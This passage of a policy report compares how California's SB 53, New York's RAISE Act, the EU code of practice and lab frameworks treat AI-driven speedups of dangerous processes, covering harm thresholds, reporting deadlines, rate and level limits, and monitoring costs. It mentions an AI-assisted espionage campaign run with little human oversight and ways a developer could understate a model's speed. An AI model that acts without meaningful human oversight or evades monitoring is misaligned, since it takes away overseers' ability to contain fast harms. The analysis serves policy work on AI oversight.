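California's SB 53 covers risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, first passed the legislature with a threshold of 100 people, but later amendments brought it close to California's law. Both laws' thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

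The California law excludes many speed-only gains in two ways. First, it doesn't count risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, so it wouldn't cover an AI system that only finds such information faster, like the archivist's search at the start of this report. Second, it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a human team uses AI to work five times as fast but still directs each step, the attack probably isn't covered. In the espionage campaign, people still made a few important decisions per break-in, and lawyers could argue over whether that was meaningful oversight.

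The law also applies its limit to each incident separately, so it doesn't cover harm that adds up when attacks become more frequent. A group that used to carry out one attack a year, causing $300 million in damage, might now carry out five. Together they would cause $1.5 billion in damage, but none would reach the limit. The law would cover them only if a regulator treated all five as a single incident.

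The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models don't set a threshold for deaths or damage. The code names four risks that developers must assess: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For other risks, it lists characteristics to consider, including high velocity, meaning that a risk could develop faster than people can contain it. This is the clearest recognition of speed in the three sets of rules, but developers that sign the code still have to decide what speed is too high.

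### Reporting deadlines

Each set of rules also gives developers a deadline for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

| Rules | First report due |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious harm |

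None of these deadlines would help stop a fast event. The flash crash of 2010 was over in about half an hour, and Knight Capital lost its money in 45 minutes. Even with a 24-hour deadline, the report would have come the next day.

A report can still prevent the next incident, because attackers often reuse the same flaw and a warning after the first attack gives other targets time to protect themselves. If a second group needs a week to copy an attack, a report filed at New York's 72-hour deadline leaves the other targets four days to prepare, while one filed at California's ordinary 15-day deadline arrives eight days after the second attack. The authorities would also have to pass the warning on quickly.

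Reporting deadlines generally run from when a developer learns of an incident, not from when it starts. If an intruder goes unnoticed for 14 days, as in the median case that Mandiant investigated in 2025, a California report could arrive on day 29. In such a case, faster detection would help more than a shorter deadline, which would do little to shorten the first two weeks and might make reports less informative.

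### Limiting the rate or the level

Some proposals would slow AI development as a whole instead of setting thresholds for particular harms. A rate limit restricts how quickly AI may improve, while a level limit restricts how capable a model may become before its developer has to show that enough safeguards are in place.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and its first results on Astra, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. This worked something like a circuit breaker, since staff used the pause to strengthen security and monitoring. But OpenAI chose when to pause and resume, and no competitor had to stop.

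On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that several companies share level limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each limit before going further. The limits would change as confidence in safety improved and as people's own abilities grew. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it hasn't said where that limit should be or what would count as passing.

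A series of level limits can also act as a rate limit, because each check takes time. If a developer needs four months to reach the next limit and two months to show that its safeguards work, each step takes six months. If AI then makes development twice as fast, each step takes four months, so overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast. Even if development took no time, progress couldn't be more than three times as fast. This is Amdahl's law with a deliberate bottleneck. The checks limit the rate this way only if developers don't start on the next step during the check, and if AI doesn't make the checks faster or lead people to rush them.

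The choice of measure matters as well. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better.

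A limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would be a poor way to limit speed. A model's perplexity stays the same if a company moves it to faster chips, runs a thousand copies of it or gives it better tools. The limit can also miss gains in ability, because reinforcement learning, in which models improve through trial and error, can make a model much better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text.

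A direct rate limit would avoid some of these problems but be harder to measure. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic fell both above and below a factor of 2, so nobody could have said whether the company was breaking a rule that allowed no more than a doubling. In July, Anthropic changed its own threshold again and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One question had been whether AI could meet it by preventing a slowdown while the overall pace stayed the same, and Anthropic decided that it couldn't.

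Both kinds of limit also depend on competitors. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its main rivals have strong safeguards. It argues that if a careful company paused in other circumstances, less careful ones would set the pace. OpenAI wants to combine agreements between companies with government action that changes their incentives and makes monitoring easier. Market-wide trading halts are possible because there is a shared signal and a duty to obey it. OpenAI's approach would supply both for AI, but neither exists yet.

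### The case against speed clauses

One response to the gaps in the frameworks would be to count any large speedup of a dangerous process as reaching a threshold. The main objection is that this would cover many ordinary productivity gains. Customers buy AI largely to do familiar work faster, and the same help with reading papers, writing code or planning experiments is useful to almost everyone. If each new model made this work somewhat faster, each could reach the threshold, and companies would have to add safeguards that mostly affected honest users. Safeguards can also be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new internal monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

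The other objection is that outsiders could hardly check whether a company had complied. Calculating an acceleration factor requires measuring how long the work takes without AI, and such measurements are often poor. If the baseline were wrong by a factor of 2.3, as METR's might be, a measured speedup of 5 could really be anything from about 2 to 12. A company could also make its model look slower by comparing it with faster people. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's new risk reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself, and a speed rule would add another self-reported figure.

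These objections are strong against a rule based only on the acceleration factor, but weaker against one based on whether a dangerous process can now finish before anyone can stop it. If responders need 14 days, the second rule would ignore a cut from 100 days to 50 but apply to a cut from 50 to 10. It wouldn't require a precise measurement of how long the work used to take, because it compares the new duration with the response time. Testers would still have to time the process with AI, which is difficult, but they wouldn't have to find people willing to do the whole job without it.

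A developer would need to know the response time, which varies by victim. Some threats have a reasonable public figure, such as the three days US agencies now have to patch the most urgent flaws. For others, attackers could learn from a published figure how fast they need to be. The developer could keep such a figure out of its public framework and share it with a regulator or an outside reviewer, as Anthropic's policy already allows for other sensitive parts of its risk reports.
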